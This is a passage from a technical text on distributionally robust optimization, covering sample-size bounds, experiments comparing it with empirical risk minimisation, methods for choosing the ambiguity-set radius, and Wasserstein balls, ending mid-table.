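Rare events explain the slower rates. Let the loss be $M$ with small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The opponent can raise the event's share to roughly $(k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}\,p^{1/k_*}$. If $p = 1/n$, the sample has a 37% chance of missing the event, as in the earlier case of rare hard examples. When it does, the worst-case risk on the training data is 0, although the true worst-case risk is of order $M n^{-1/k_*}$. No method can avoid this error, because a sample without the event looks the same as one from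 a population in which the event never happens. Duchi and Namkoong use this idea to prove lower bounds that match their rates up to logarithmic factors, both for estimating the worst-case risk and for minimising it.

Their lower bound for estimating the risk also contains a term of order $M/\sqrt{n\,p_k}$, where $p_k$ is the share of the smallest group that the ball covers. The relevant sample size is then roughly the number of training examples in that group. With 60,000 examples and a χ² radius of 50, that number is about 594. It seems sensible, as a rule of thumb, to consider the dataset too small for that radius if 594 examples would not be enough to evaluate a model.

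The upper bound is much less useful as a number. For the same 60,000 examples and radius, the theorem's constants give an error bound of about $46M$ for a single fixed model at 95% confidence, though the loss never exceeds $M$. The slow rates may also be too pessimistic for a particular problem, because they hold for the least favourable distribution. Duchi and Namkoong show that, under smoothness conditions, the trained parameters converge at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

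Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, extended earlier results to divergences of almost any shape. When the loss lies between $-B$ and $B$, the number of examples needed to estimate the worst-case risk of one fixed model within $\epsilon$ depends on how fast $f(t)/t$ grows.

| Ambiguity set | Examples that suffice for every distribution, up to constants and logarithms |
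|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | $(B/\epsilon)^2/\alpha$ |
| Cressie-Read, k > 1 (fixed radius) | $(B/\epsilon)^{\max(2,\,k_*)}$ |
| KL, radius ρ | $(B/\epsilon)^2\, e^{4\rho B/\epsilon}$ |
| Total variation, Hellinger, KL with the distributions swapped, Cressie-Read with k < 1 | No finite number |

For the divergences in the last row, $f(t)/t$ levels off as $t$ grows. Raising an event's probability from $p$ to $q$ adds about $p f(q/p)$ to the divergence, and this approaches a fixed multiple of $q$ as $p$ goes to zero. A fixed radius therefore lets the opponent raise any event with nonzero probability to some fixed share, however rare it was. But distinguishing a probability $p$ from zero takes about $1/p$ examples, and $p$ can be arbitrarily small. Li notes that a uniform bound returns if the opponent may also put probability on events that $P_0$ rules out. The difficulty therefore comes from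 the usual restriction to reweightings.

KL has a finite bound, but at the radii needed to protect small groups, estimating the worst-case risk can require an impractical number of examples. A KL ball of radius 4.61 covers every 1% subpopulation, but it also lets the opponent raise an event's probability from four in a trillion to 10%. For losses between 0 and $B$, Li's lower bound implies that even with 100 billion examples, for any method there is a distribution on which it misses the worst-case risk by at least $0.05B$ with a probability of at least one quarter. A χ² ball that covers the same subpopulations lets the opponent raise the same event's probability only to about 0.002%.

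The exact number of examples needed for KL is still uncertain. Li's upper and lower bounds both grow exponentially, but the exponent in the upper bound is eight times the one in the lower bound, so the two can differ enormously at any given $\epsilon$. Li also leaves open how the results extend from evaluating one model to training, which Duchi and Namkoong cover for $k > 1$.

### What early experiments gained and gave up

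Experiments on real data show how much average performance DRO has lost in practice, within the range that theory allows. Duchi and Namkoong ran the best-known early comparison of ERM and DRO. They took 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and replaced up to 10% of them with typed digits in various fonts. They gave the classifier no information about which images were typed. It was a linear model on features from a small neural network, trained either by ERM or with a χ² ball of radius 50. The table gives the percentage of typed test digits that each version got wrong, with ERM first and DRO second.

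| Typed share of training data | All typed digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 | Digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4 → 16.8 | 30.1 → 26.0 | 35.6 → 38.4 | 6.7 → 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 12.1 → 10.4 | 22.0 → 17.0 | 21.1 → 14.3 | 6.9 → 7.0 |
| 0.17% | 11.1 → 9.5 | 19.0 → 10.8 | 19.7 → 12.8 | 6.9 → 7.2 |
| 1% | 6.0 → 5.2 | 10.7 → 5.8 | 8.0 → 8.0 | 4.9 → 3.5 |
| 1.67% | 5.1 → 3.8 | 9.4 → 4.1 | 6.6 → 5.9 | 4.6 → 3.5 |
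| 10% | 2.1 → 0.6 | 3.4 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.4 | 2.7 → 0.7 |

DRO made fewer errors on typed digits overall in every row, and the gains on the 9s were often large. It did slightly worse on the easy typed 3s at 0.1% and 0.17%, and worse on typed 6s when the training data contained no typed digits. In that case the opponent could only put more weight on unusual handwriting, and there is no particular reason for that to help with fonts. The relative gains are largest in the bottom row, where each typed digit makes up 1% of the training data. That is also where a radius of 50 becomes large enough to cover a single typed digit as a subpopulation, though this may be a coincidence.

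On handwritten digits, DRO's error rate was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher, with both methods below 1%. Weighting the changes for handwritten and typed digits by their shares in the 10% typed mixture gives a change in total error of between −0.06 and +0.03 points, so DRO leaves average error roughly unchanged. With 1% typed digits, the same calculation gives an increase of about 0.1 to 0.2 points. The increase in error on handwritten digits is small partly because the classifier was already so accurate on them.

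In their regression experiment, they predicted violent crime rates in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes, under absolute loss. Over 50 random splits of the data, they compared DRO over a χ² ball with the lasso, ridge regression and a combination of the two. DRO's median error was similar or slightly higher, but its largest errors were much smaller. As the radius grew, the median error rose slowly and the maximum fell. This pattern is expected from an objective that gives no weight to losses below a threshold, and ordinary regularisation did not reproduce it.

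The third dataset had 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images each. Duchi and Namkoong used a separate linear classifier for each breed and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the top five. Accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% under ERM to 17% under DRO, and average accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. Performance on the breeds that did worst under ERM improved as the radius increased to 10, then declined.

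Both columns improve, so the result can't be a trade-off between them, and the authors say this makes it difficult to draw conclusions. They suspect a regularisation effect. Class imbalance is another possible reason. Only 0.8% of the examples are positive in each breed's classification problem, and extra weight on hard examples could partly correct for that. If so, the simpler method of reweighting the positives might have achieved much of the gain.

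In a simulation with 100 training examples, they also tested shifts outside this ball. They rotated the labelling rule until it was fully reversed, which corresponds to a χ² divergence of about 3.6, compared with the ball's radius of 0.5. ERM had the lowest average loss without a shift, and the most robust version ($k = 1.5$) had the lowest under large shifts. The robust version may have done better there because it was more cautious rather than because it found a better rule, since smaller weights reduce the hinge loss (which grows with confident mistakes) when predictions are wrong.

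Levy and colleagues repeated the digit experiment in 2020 with 600 typed images added to the MNIST training set. They measured the loss on the worst combination of digit and type (handwritten or typed), which was usually the typed 9s. DRO lowered this loss by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, while the average loss was slightly worse and average accuracy did not visibly change. Accuracy on the worst group rose only slightly, so on this dataset DRO improved the classifier's predicted probabilities for that group more than its accuracy.

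On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, the decline in average performance was clearer. Levy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a network that others had trained by ERM. On the ten worst classes, DRO lowered the loss by 5.6% to 9% and raised accuracy by about four percentage points. The average loss rose by up to 10%, and average accuracy fell by about one point. Ten classes contain about 500 of the 50,000 test images, so DRO classified about 20 more of those images correctly but made roughly 500 more errors overall. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious mistakes in those classes are, but the trade-off is much less favourable than in the first step of the two-group example, which sacrificed little average performance.

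The radius in these experiments was too small to guarantee protection for the groups on which success was measured. For both datasets, Levy and colleagues used a χ² radius of 1, which covers only subpopulations that make up at least a third of the data. Typed digits made up about 1% of the digit training set, and typed 9s about 0.1%, so the improvement on those groups is an empirical result that the ball did not guarantee. The researchers chose the size of the ambiguity set using validation data from the subgroups, so the method used some information about the groups. They expected methods that target labelled subgroups directly to do better still.

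### Recent tests on tabular data

These comparisons all used simple models on fixed features. Later work uses richer models and tabular data, where unlabelled subpopulations are common. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025), for example, includes tabular tasks with heavy-tailed targets, class imbalance and an extreme shift between training and test data.

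The baselines in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) show the size of the problem. They are standard methods without robust training, and their scores are averaged over five datasets.

| Method | Mean score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained by ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
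| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 72.8 | 46.0 |
| TabDPT (pre-trained tabular model) | 72.6 | 46.2 |
| TabICL (pre-trained tabular model) | 73.6 | 47.5 |

Each method's worst score is 26 to 27.5 points below its mean, so the choice of model barely changes that gap. But switching from the ERM network to TabICL raises the mean by 1.4 points and the worst score by 2.9. A fair test of DRO on such data should therefore compare it with the best available model trained normally, as well as with the same network trained by ERM.

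The ranking varies between datasets. On the bank dataset, the ERM network has the highest worst score of the five, at 42.0, compared with 40.4 for TabICL and 33.9 for XGBoost. The network's score has a reported spread of about four points, so its lead over TabICL could easily be noise, but its lead over XGBoost is less likely to be.

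## Setting the radius from data

When the ball is meant to cover sampling error, a confidence level determines its radius. No such rule exists for distribution shift, so the modeller must set the radius using something else, such as held-out data that resemble the shift of concern, a judgement about which groups matter, or a second source of data.

### Why cross-validation tends to pick zero

The usual way to tune a parameter is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) applies this to the radius, using either a single held-out set or $k$-fold cross-validation, which repeats the split $k$ times and takes more computation but has better statistical properties. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) gives two reasons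 for preferring cross-validation to a theoretical radius. The theoretical radius usually depends on unknown constants, and it is typically too conservative even when they are known.

Average loss is the right score if the distribution won't change and nothing else matters. But DRO accepts a higher average loss to reduce the worst-case loss, so choosing the radius with the lowest average loss tends to give ERM or something close to it. In the two-group problem from the last section, 90% of the data are at 0, 10% are at 1, and the ERM estimate is 0.1. Suppose we choose among the four estimates in that section's table (0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5). With 100 validation examples, cross-validation selects a robust estimate over 0.1 only if more than 15 of the examples come from the minority, which happens about 4% of the time.

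Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found the same on real data. They chose a portfolio of 10 industry funds using only 50 monthly returns, so the estimated distribution was very uncertain. Every level of robustness still lowered the estimated average utility on new data, so choosing the level by that average would have selected ERM. In a logistic regression on breast cancer data, a little robustness raised the average log-likelihood by only 1.1%. They attribute such gains to an effect that can be positive or negative and vanishes as $n$ grows, which fits Lam's theorem.

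### The mean-variance frontier

Gotoh and colleagues therefore judge each candidate by both the mean and the variance of its loss on new data. They work with the penalised form of DRO, and their robustness parameter is $1/\lambda$ in the notation here. (They also maximise a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed.) For a smooth divergence with curvature 1 at $t = 1$ and a large $\lambda$,

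$$\sup_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i - \lambda D_f(q)\Big\} \;\approx\; \bar\ell + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{2\lambda}.$$

With the losses 0 to 4 and $\lambda = 2$, the right side is $2 + 2/4 = 2.5$, the same as the exact χ² value found earlier.

Their main theorem compares what this penalty does to the mean and to the variance. Let $\theta^*$ be the model with the lowest expected loss, $H$ the curvature matrix of the expected loss at $\theta^*$, and $c$ the covariance between the loss and its gradient there. In large samples the penalised solution lies near $\theta^* - H^{-1}c/\lambda$. Compared with $\theta^*$, and to leading order,

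$$\text{the mean rises by } \frac{c^\top H^{-1}c}{2\lambda^2} \quad\text{and the variance falls by } \frac{2\,c^\top H^{-1}c}{\lambda}.$$

The variance falls in proportion to the distance moved from $\theta^*$, as the minority's loss does in the two-group problem, while the mean rises only with the square of that distance. Each unit added to the mean therefore reduces the variance by $4\lambda$ units. This trade-off is very favourable when $\lambda$ is large and steadily worsens as $\lambda$ falls. The theorem requires a smooth, strictly convex loss and doesn't cover small $\lambda$. If $c$ is zero, as when errors are symmetric around the prediction, robustness has no leading-order effect on the mean or the variance.

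In the portfolio example, $\lambda = 1/3$ reduced the estimated variance by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. Utility here is $-e^{-R}$ for a monthly return $R$, which is close to −1 for any ordinary portfolio, so the 0.07% loss corresponds to roughly 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 a year. Many investors would accept that loss for such a large cut in variance, but it isn't negligible. In the logistic regression, $\lambda = 2.5$ gave about the same average log-likelihood as ERM and reduced its variance by almost 40%.

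Nobody can compute the true means and variances without knowing $P_0$, so Gotoh and colleagues estimate them with the bootstrap, which treats the training data as if they were the population:

1. Draw $n$ examples from the training data with replacement.
2. Train the robust model on this resample once for each candidate $\lambda$.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each model's loss over the original training data.
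4. Repeat with new resamples (they used 25 for the logistic regression and 50 for the portfolio).
5. For each $\lambda$, average the means. Average the variances as well, and add the variance of the means across resamples.
6. Plot the resulting pairs and pick a point before further cuts in variance become expensive.

The procedure computes a curve from the training data, and the modeller still has to choose a point on it. For the portfolio, they judged values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.5 reasonable. In tests on three later 50-month periods, more robust portfolios again had lower average utility and lower variance.

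The curve's shape is easier to trust than its level. A resample contains about 63% of the distinct training examples, so step 3 partly evaluates each model on data it was trained on. In a simulated inventory problem, the bootstrap curve's shape approached the true curve's as the sample grew from 10 to 50. A more serious limitation is that every resample comes from the same data. If the training set contains no examples of some group, the curve can't show how badly a model does on that group. It can show how sensitive the average is to changes in the weights of the training examples, but not how large a change to expect.

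Gotoh and colleagues also tested the practice of fixing a confidence level in advance. They built KL balls meant to contain the true distribution of returns with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence, and worked out which $\lambda$ gives the same portfolio as each ball. These values were all between 0.016 and 0.018, at least 11 times smaller than the values they considered reasonable. The resulting portfolios had low variance but lost a lot of expected utility. The confidence level hardly mattered, because covering a whole distribution requires a large ball at any of the usual levels. This evidence comes from one small dataset, but it matches the earlier comparison of coverage radii.

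Variance is the right second quantity for only some balls. *Worst-case sensitivity* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2020) defines a general replacement, the rate at which the worst-case expected loss starts to rise as the ambiguity set grows from a single distribution. For a mixture of the mean and CVaR, for example, this sensitivity is CVaR minus the mean. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the sensitivity to draw the frontier and proposes choosing the size of the set from it. Someone worried about a small group could therefore plot the average loss against CVaR minus the average, which leaves out variation among the easy examples.

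### Validation on stand-in groups

Duchi and Namkoong instead keep a single score but compute it on data that are harder than average, so that differences within the training data can stand in for differences between the training data and future data. They propose two ways to do this, both of which set the Cressie-Read exponent $k$ along with the radius.

One version needs only the training data. It sorts the examples by outcome and splits them into five equal groups, then puts 80% of each group into a common training set and the rest into a validation set for that group. It trains a model for every pair of $k$ and $\rho$, computes the model's average loss on each of the five validation sets, and picks the pair whose highest loss is lowest. The other version also needs a small sample from a subpopulation on which models do worse than average, and picks the pair with the lowest average loss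 on that sample.

Duchi and Namkoong tested the outcome-sorting version on simulated regression data with 1,000 training examples. One tenth of the examples followed a different linear relationship from the rest, and only an oracle benchmark used information about which ones did. The selected model had a lower loss on this minority than the ERM model, and its average loss was only slightly higher.

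In a harder simulation, each example had a hidden value $G$ between 0 and 1, and the regression coefficients varied linearly from one vector at $G = 0$ to another at $G = 1$. Low values were less common, and the test group was $G = 0$. Outcome sorting selected a model somewhat more conservative than necessary. An extra sample of 100 examples with $G = 0.5$ led to good performance on the test group with little loss in average performance, even though 0.5 is far from 0.

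The design may explain part of that success. The mean of $G$ in their set-up is 0.6, so ERM learns the coefficients for $G = 0.6$. The coefficients for $G = 0.5$ lie halfway between the two extremes and therefore minimise the highest loss over all groups. The extra sample thus favoured the model with the best worst-case loss. In units of the squared distance between the extreme coefficient vectors, moving from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the average excess loss from 0.09 to 0.10 and lowers it for $G = 0$ from 0.36 to 0.25. An extra sample from $G = 0.3$ would have favoured a model that is worse both on average and for the groups near $G = 1$. The test group was also less unusual than it sounds, because about 7% of the training examples have $G$ below 0.1, although none has exactly 0.

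Sorting by outcome can mislead when the outcome is noisy. Suppose $Y$ is the sum of a predictor and an error, both standard normal. In the fifth of the data with the highest outcomes, the average outcome is 1.98 but the correct model predicts 0.99 on average, because these examples were selected partly for their large positive errors. A perfect model therefore looks biased on that group, and a model whose predictions are too extreme can score better. The noise in Duchi and Namkoong's simulations had a variance of only 0.01, too little for this to matter. Each score also depends on few examples, since a dataset of 1,000 leaves only 40 from that group in each of the five validation sets.

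Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, developed the idea for neural networks. They observe that many robust methods rely on "heuristic or even arbitrary choices" for the size of the ambiguity set. Their procedure needs group labels and places the examples of each group along a line so that images with similar features are close together. They hold out the 20% of examples at one end of the line, then the 20% at the other, and choose the radius that gives the highest accuracy on the minority groups. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with land or water in the background, the line separated waterbirds with long beaks from those with short ones.

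That is a more realistic shift than a random split can produce, and it doesn't select on noise in the outcome. But the smallest group in the standard Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land, has only 56 birds. A fifth of them is about 11 birds, so one bird changes the measured accuracy by about nine percentage points.

### Learning from past errors

A forecaster has another option, because each new outcome shows how far off the last forecast was. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict the radius from current conditions. Let $e$ be the size of a forecast error, scaled by the predicted spread. The training loss for the radius is

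$$(\tau - 1\{e \le \rho\})(e - \rho).$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the loss is 0.9 for a radius that is one unit too small and 0.1 for one that is one unit too large. Its average is lowest when the radius exceeds 90% of the errors. The paper adds this term to the loss from the decisions to keep the radius from shrinking to zero, and adds a penalty on the radius's size to keep it from growing without limit. The same problem of shrinking to zero arises in cross-validation, because training a radius only for low average loss does little to keep it above zero.

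*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) scores each radius by how often the worst-case risk is at least as high as the average loss on a validation batch. This tests the bound directly and doesn't favour a small radius merely because it lowers the average loss. The paper warns that covering a batch average is not the same as covering the population mean or containing the whole distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses separate data for fitting, calibration and testing, so that a learned radius isn't checked against the errors it was fitted to.

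All three approaches can handle kinds of shift that recur in the historical data. If the past errors came from quiet years, the radius will be too small for a crisis.

### Starting from a group size or a loss target

The modeller can also fix the level of protection before looking at any validation loss. They choose the smallest share of the population worth protecting, say 10%, and either use CVaR at level 0.1 or convert the share into a radius. The share is a judgement, but people outside statistics can discuss it, unlike a divergence of 4.5.

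As with a fixed radius, choosing a small share can raise the average loss a lot, and the sample has to contain enough examples from a group of that size.

One can also set the radius by choosing a target for the acceptable loss and then finding the most robust model whose worst-case risk stays within it. Gotoh and colleagues call this the satisficing approach. If the target in the two-group problem is 0.20, the lowest feasible CVaR level is about 0.36, the estimate is about 0.28 and the average loss is 0.12. The model then meets the target for every group that makes up at least 36% of the data. This approach is useful when a contract or safety requirement already specifies the loss. The drawback is that the training data determine which groups are protected. If the task becomes harder, a group must make up a larger share of the data to be protected, so small groups lose protection without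 anyone deciding that they should.

### Tuning λ

Many training methods use the penalised form, so their users tune $\lambda$ instead of $\rho$. The scale of the search changes, but users still need a score to compare values. Average validation loss will tend to favour a very large $\lambda$, just as it favours a small radius.

The main practical difficulty is choosing a search range for $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ has the same units as the loss. For χ², the matching radius is $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(2\lambda^2)$ as long as no weight reaches zero, so one can measure the standard deviation of the ERM model's training losses and set $\lambda$ to multiples of it. Setting $\lambda$ to five standard deviations gives a radius of 0.02, two gives 0.125, and one gives 0.5. These are only starting points, since the losses change during training. After training, one can compute the divergence of the final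 weights and report it as the actual radius.

The penalised form gives a bound that covers reweightings of the training data by any amount. This bound holds for every $\lambda$, including one chosen by looking at the data.

### Narrowing the set

A large radius raises the average loss partly because the ball includes distributions that other information could rule out. In the two-group problem, a χ² ball of radius 0.5 gave an average loss of 0.18 because it let the minority's share reach 40%. If we know from a reliable survey that this share can't exceed 20%, we can exclude the distributions above that limit. The DRO solution is then 0.2, and the average loss falls to 0.10.

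Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study this approach for any number of sources. Each source has its own ambiguity set, and the opponent may use only distributions that belong to all of them. The type and radius of each set reflect the flaw in its source. For a sample with a known fraction of outliers, they suggest a total variation ball with a radius based on that fraction. For a sample from a related population, such as the patients of a larger hospital, they suggest a Wasserstein ball with a radius based on the difference between the populations. This divides the question of how far one unknown distribution might move into several smaller questions, some of which have answers.

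The intersection is less conservative than a single set built from all the sources, but it is hard to compute with. Known exact methods for Wasserstein balls enumerate every combination of one example per source, so three sources with 100 examples each give a million combinations. Even deciding whether the balls share a distribution is NP-hard in general. Şen and colleagues derive upper bounds that avoid the enumeration and can be used to train neural networks. When they trained a classifier from noisy moments and histograms, the better of their bounds roughly halved the suboptimality of models that used one ambiguity set alone.

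Each radius matters more when sets are intersected, because the intersection excludes the true distribution if any one set does. If three sets each contain it with 95% confidence, then without further assumptions we can claim only 85% confidence that all three do. An empty intersection shows that the sets conflict, but a small intersection that excludes the true distribution can go unnoticed.

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, narrow the set without a second source. They minimise

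$$(1-w)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i \;+\; w\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

for a mixing weight $w$ between 0 and 1. This is itself a DRO problem, in which the opponent controls only a fraction $w$ of the distribution and the other $1-w$ stays at $\hat{P}_n$. Raising $w$ leads from ERM to full DRO through a range of decisions in between.

For χ² the new parameter is often redundant. Mixing shrinks every departure from equal weights by the factor $w$, so it multiplies the divergence by $w^2$. As long as no weight in the original ball reaches zero, a mixture with weight $w$ and radius $\rho$ is the same problem as plain DRO with radius $w^2\rho$. In the five-loss example, $w = 0.5$ with a radius of 0.25 and plain DRO with a radius of 0.0625 both have a value of 2.5. The two problems differ for large balls, because under a mixture every training example keeps at least $1-w$ of its original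 weight. This limits the influence of a few extreme examples, but it also prevents the opponent from putting all the weight on one subpopulation.

Tsang and Shehadeh prove that, under mild assumptions, some $w$ makes the minimised objective an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable expected loss. ERM's minimum is too low on average and a large ball's is too high, so the right $w$ lies between these extremes. Finding it exactly would require knowing $P_0$. Unbiasedness also concerns sampling error rather than shift.

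### What survives tuning

Tuning the radius preserves the basic guarantee for reweightings of the training data inside the ball, but it can invalidate the confidence level of a statement about $P_0$. If each of ten candidates has a bound that holds with 95% confidence, the bound for the selected one may hold less than 95% of the time. A simple fix is to require 99.5% confidence for each, so that all ten bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. For a one-sided bound on the expected loss of a single model, this widens the margin from 1.645 to 2.576 standard errors. With enough data, it is better to choose the radius first and then estimate the worst-case risk on examples not used in training or selection.

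The procedures give very different answers in the two-group problem. The table assumes that validation samples match the population shares exactly. For the frontier, it uses the first step away from ERM, which lowers the variance of the loss by 44% and raises the average loss by 0.01.

| Procedure | Information needed besides training data | Estimate | Average loss | Minority loss | Protection one can claim after tuning |
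|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on average loss | None | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | None against shift if it selects ERM |
| Mean-variance frontier | An acceptable rate of exchange | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 | Shifts inside the selected ball |
| Worst of five groups by outcome | None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Shifts inside the selected ball, not the five groups as such |
| Extra sample with 40% minority | A small sample from a hard subpopulation | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Shifts inside the selected ball |
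| Smallest share of 10% | The share | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Every group of at least 10%, with the usual confidence |
| Worst-case target of 0.20 | An acceptable loss | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.52 | The target, for groups of at least 36% |
| Survey limiting the minority to 20% | A reliable second source | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 | Every distribution that fits both sources |

Choosing the radius by worst-group loss alone can make it too large. With outcome sorting, raising the radius from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the worst-group loss only from 0.26 to 0.25 but raises the average loss by 0.07. A modeller who also considers the average loss would probably stop at 0.4.

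A share or a second source seems preferable when someone can justify it before training, because the protection then has a meaning outside the dataset. If neither is available, a sample from a hard subpopulation, even one of only 100 examples, would probably help more than a better search method, because it is the only kind of validation data in the table that can reveal a group missing from the training data.

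## Balls in Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein ball around the training data lets the opponent change the examples themselves, including into inputs that nobody has observed. A χ² or KL ball only lets the opponent change how much each example counts. If a hospital buys a new scanner that makes all its images slightly darker, reweighting the old images cannot reproduce the change.

### The cost of moving probability

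Let $d(x, x')$ be the distance between two examples. To turn one distribution into another, one needs a plan for how much probability goes from each point to each other point. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

$$W(Q, P) = \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[d(X, X')],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over joint distributions in which $X$ has distribution $Q$ and $X'$ has distribution $P$. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, note that for distributions on finitely many points this is the classical transportation problem of linear programming.

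Suppose half the training data are at 0 and half at 4, and the new distribution has half its probability at 1, a quarter at 4 and a quarter at 6. The plan with the smallest average movement moves the half at 0 by one unit, which contributes 0.5 to the average. It leaves a quarter at 4 and moves the other quarter two units to 6, which contributes another 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 1. The χ² and KL divergences are infinite, because the training data contain nothing at 1 or 6. They would still be infinite if the only change were to move the examples at 0 by 0.001, although the Wasserstein distance would then be 0.0005.

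The radius $\varepsilon$ of a Wasserstein ball has the units of the inputs, whereas a divergence radius has no units. Many papers instead limit the average squared distance to $\varepsilon^2$, which gives a ball of order 2.

### Finding the worst move for each example

The opponent now chooses where to send each example's share $1/n$ of the probability, and the average distance moved can't exceed $\varepsilon$. As with a divergence ball, a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the limit into a price. For any permitted plan, the average loss is at most

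$$\lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[\ell(\theta; X) - \lambda\, d(X, x_i)\big],$$

where $Q_i$ is the distribution of places to which example $i$ goes. No choice of $Q_i$ can make the expectation larger than the highest value of the expression inside it. Choosing the price that gives the lowest bound leads to the dual form:

$$\sup_{W(Q,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X)] = \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_\lambda(\theta;x_i)\Big\}, \qquad \phi_\lambda(\theta;x_i)=\sup_x\{\ell(\theta;x)-\lambda\,d(x,x_i)\}.$$

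The argument so far shows only that the right side is an upper bound. Gao and Kleywegt prove equality under very general conditions, mainly that the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps.

Suppose a classifier labels four training examples correctly, and their distances to the decision boundary are 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a point on the boundary counts as an error. With a radius of 0.3, the opponent can move the four examples a total distance of 1.2. Moving the nearest two to the boundary uses 0.7, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to move half of the third example's probability there. The worst-case error is $2.5/4 = 62.5\%$. The dual form gives the same value at $\lambda = 1$, where the four values of $\phi_\lambda$ are 0.8, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the bound is $0.3 + 1.3/4 = 0.625$. A χ² or KL ball of any radius would give a worst-case error of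 zero here, because every training example has zero loss.

The half-moved third example illustrates a general result of Gao and Kleywegt. Whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which each example moves to a single place, except for at most one example that splits between two. This distribution therefore has at most $n+1$ points, even though the ball contains continuous distributions.

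A worst-case distribution may not exist, and the worst-case risk may be infinite. With squared error and a ball of order 1, the opponent can move a share $s$ of the probability by $\varepsilon/s$, which stays within the radius and adds about $\varepsilon^2/s$ to the average loss. This grows without limit as $s$ shrinks, so the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius. A ball of order 2 avoids this by penalising long moves more heavily. Whether the worst-case risk is finite therefore depends partly on how fast the loss grows far from the data.

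### Why the penalty can be a norm

For some linear models the opponent's problem has an explicit answer, and it turns out to be ordinary regularisation. In logistic regression with labels $y = \pm1$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,\theta^\top x})$. Suppose the opponent can move inputs but not change labels. The loss never changes faster than $\theta^\top x$ does. Moving an input by a distance $s$ changes $\theta^\top x$ by at most $s\|\theta\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the largest change in $\theta^\top x$ per unit of distance. The average loss can therefore rise by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. The opponent can get as close to that as it likes by sending a tiny share of one example very far in the wrong direction, where the loss rises at almost the full rate. The worst-case risk is then

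$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}\big) + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, prove this exact equivalence for logistic regression and for the hinge loss of support vector machines. The choice of distance between inputs determines the norm. The table uses $\theta = (3, 4)$ and a radius of 0.1.

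| Distance between two inputs | Dual norm of θ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | 0.5 |
| Largest change in any coordinate | 7 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the changes in all coordinates | 4 | 0.4 |

Measuring distance by the largest change in any coordinate gives the lasso penalty, which tends to set some coefficients to zero. Unlike the variance penalty from a small divergence ball, these penalties do not depend on the training losses. Training a logistic regression with a norm penalty is already Wasserstein DRO, so the ball offers an interpretation of the penalty without changing the model.

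The equivalence assumes that inputs can take any value. If their range is limited, as it is for pixel intensities, the opponent can't move an example arbitrarily far, and the formula is only an upper bound.

For linear regression with squared error and a ball of order 2, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy derive a worst-case risk of

$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)} + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data and the labels again stay fixed. (Their radius is $\varepsilon^2$ in the notation here.) With the lasso penalty, minimising this gives a known method called the square-root lasso.

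A one-variable regression shows how much the penalty can increase the loss. Suppose the outcome is the sum of the input and independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, and data are unlimited. The table compares the loss without a shift, the loss when the inputs gain independent noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and the worst-case risk.

| Radius | Method | Coefficient | No shift | Random input noise | Worst case |
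|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ERM | 1 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.210 |
| 0.1 | DRO | 0.90 | 1.010 | 1.018 | 1.199 |
| 0.5 | ERM | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
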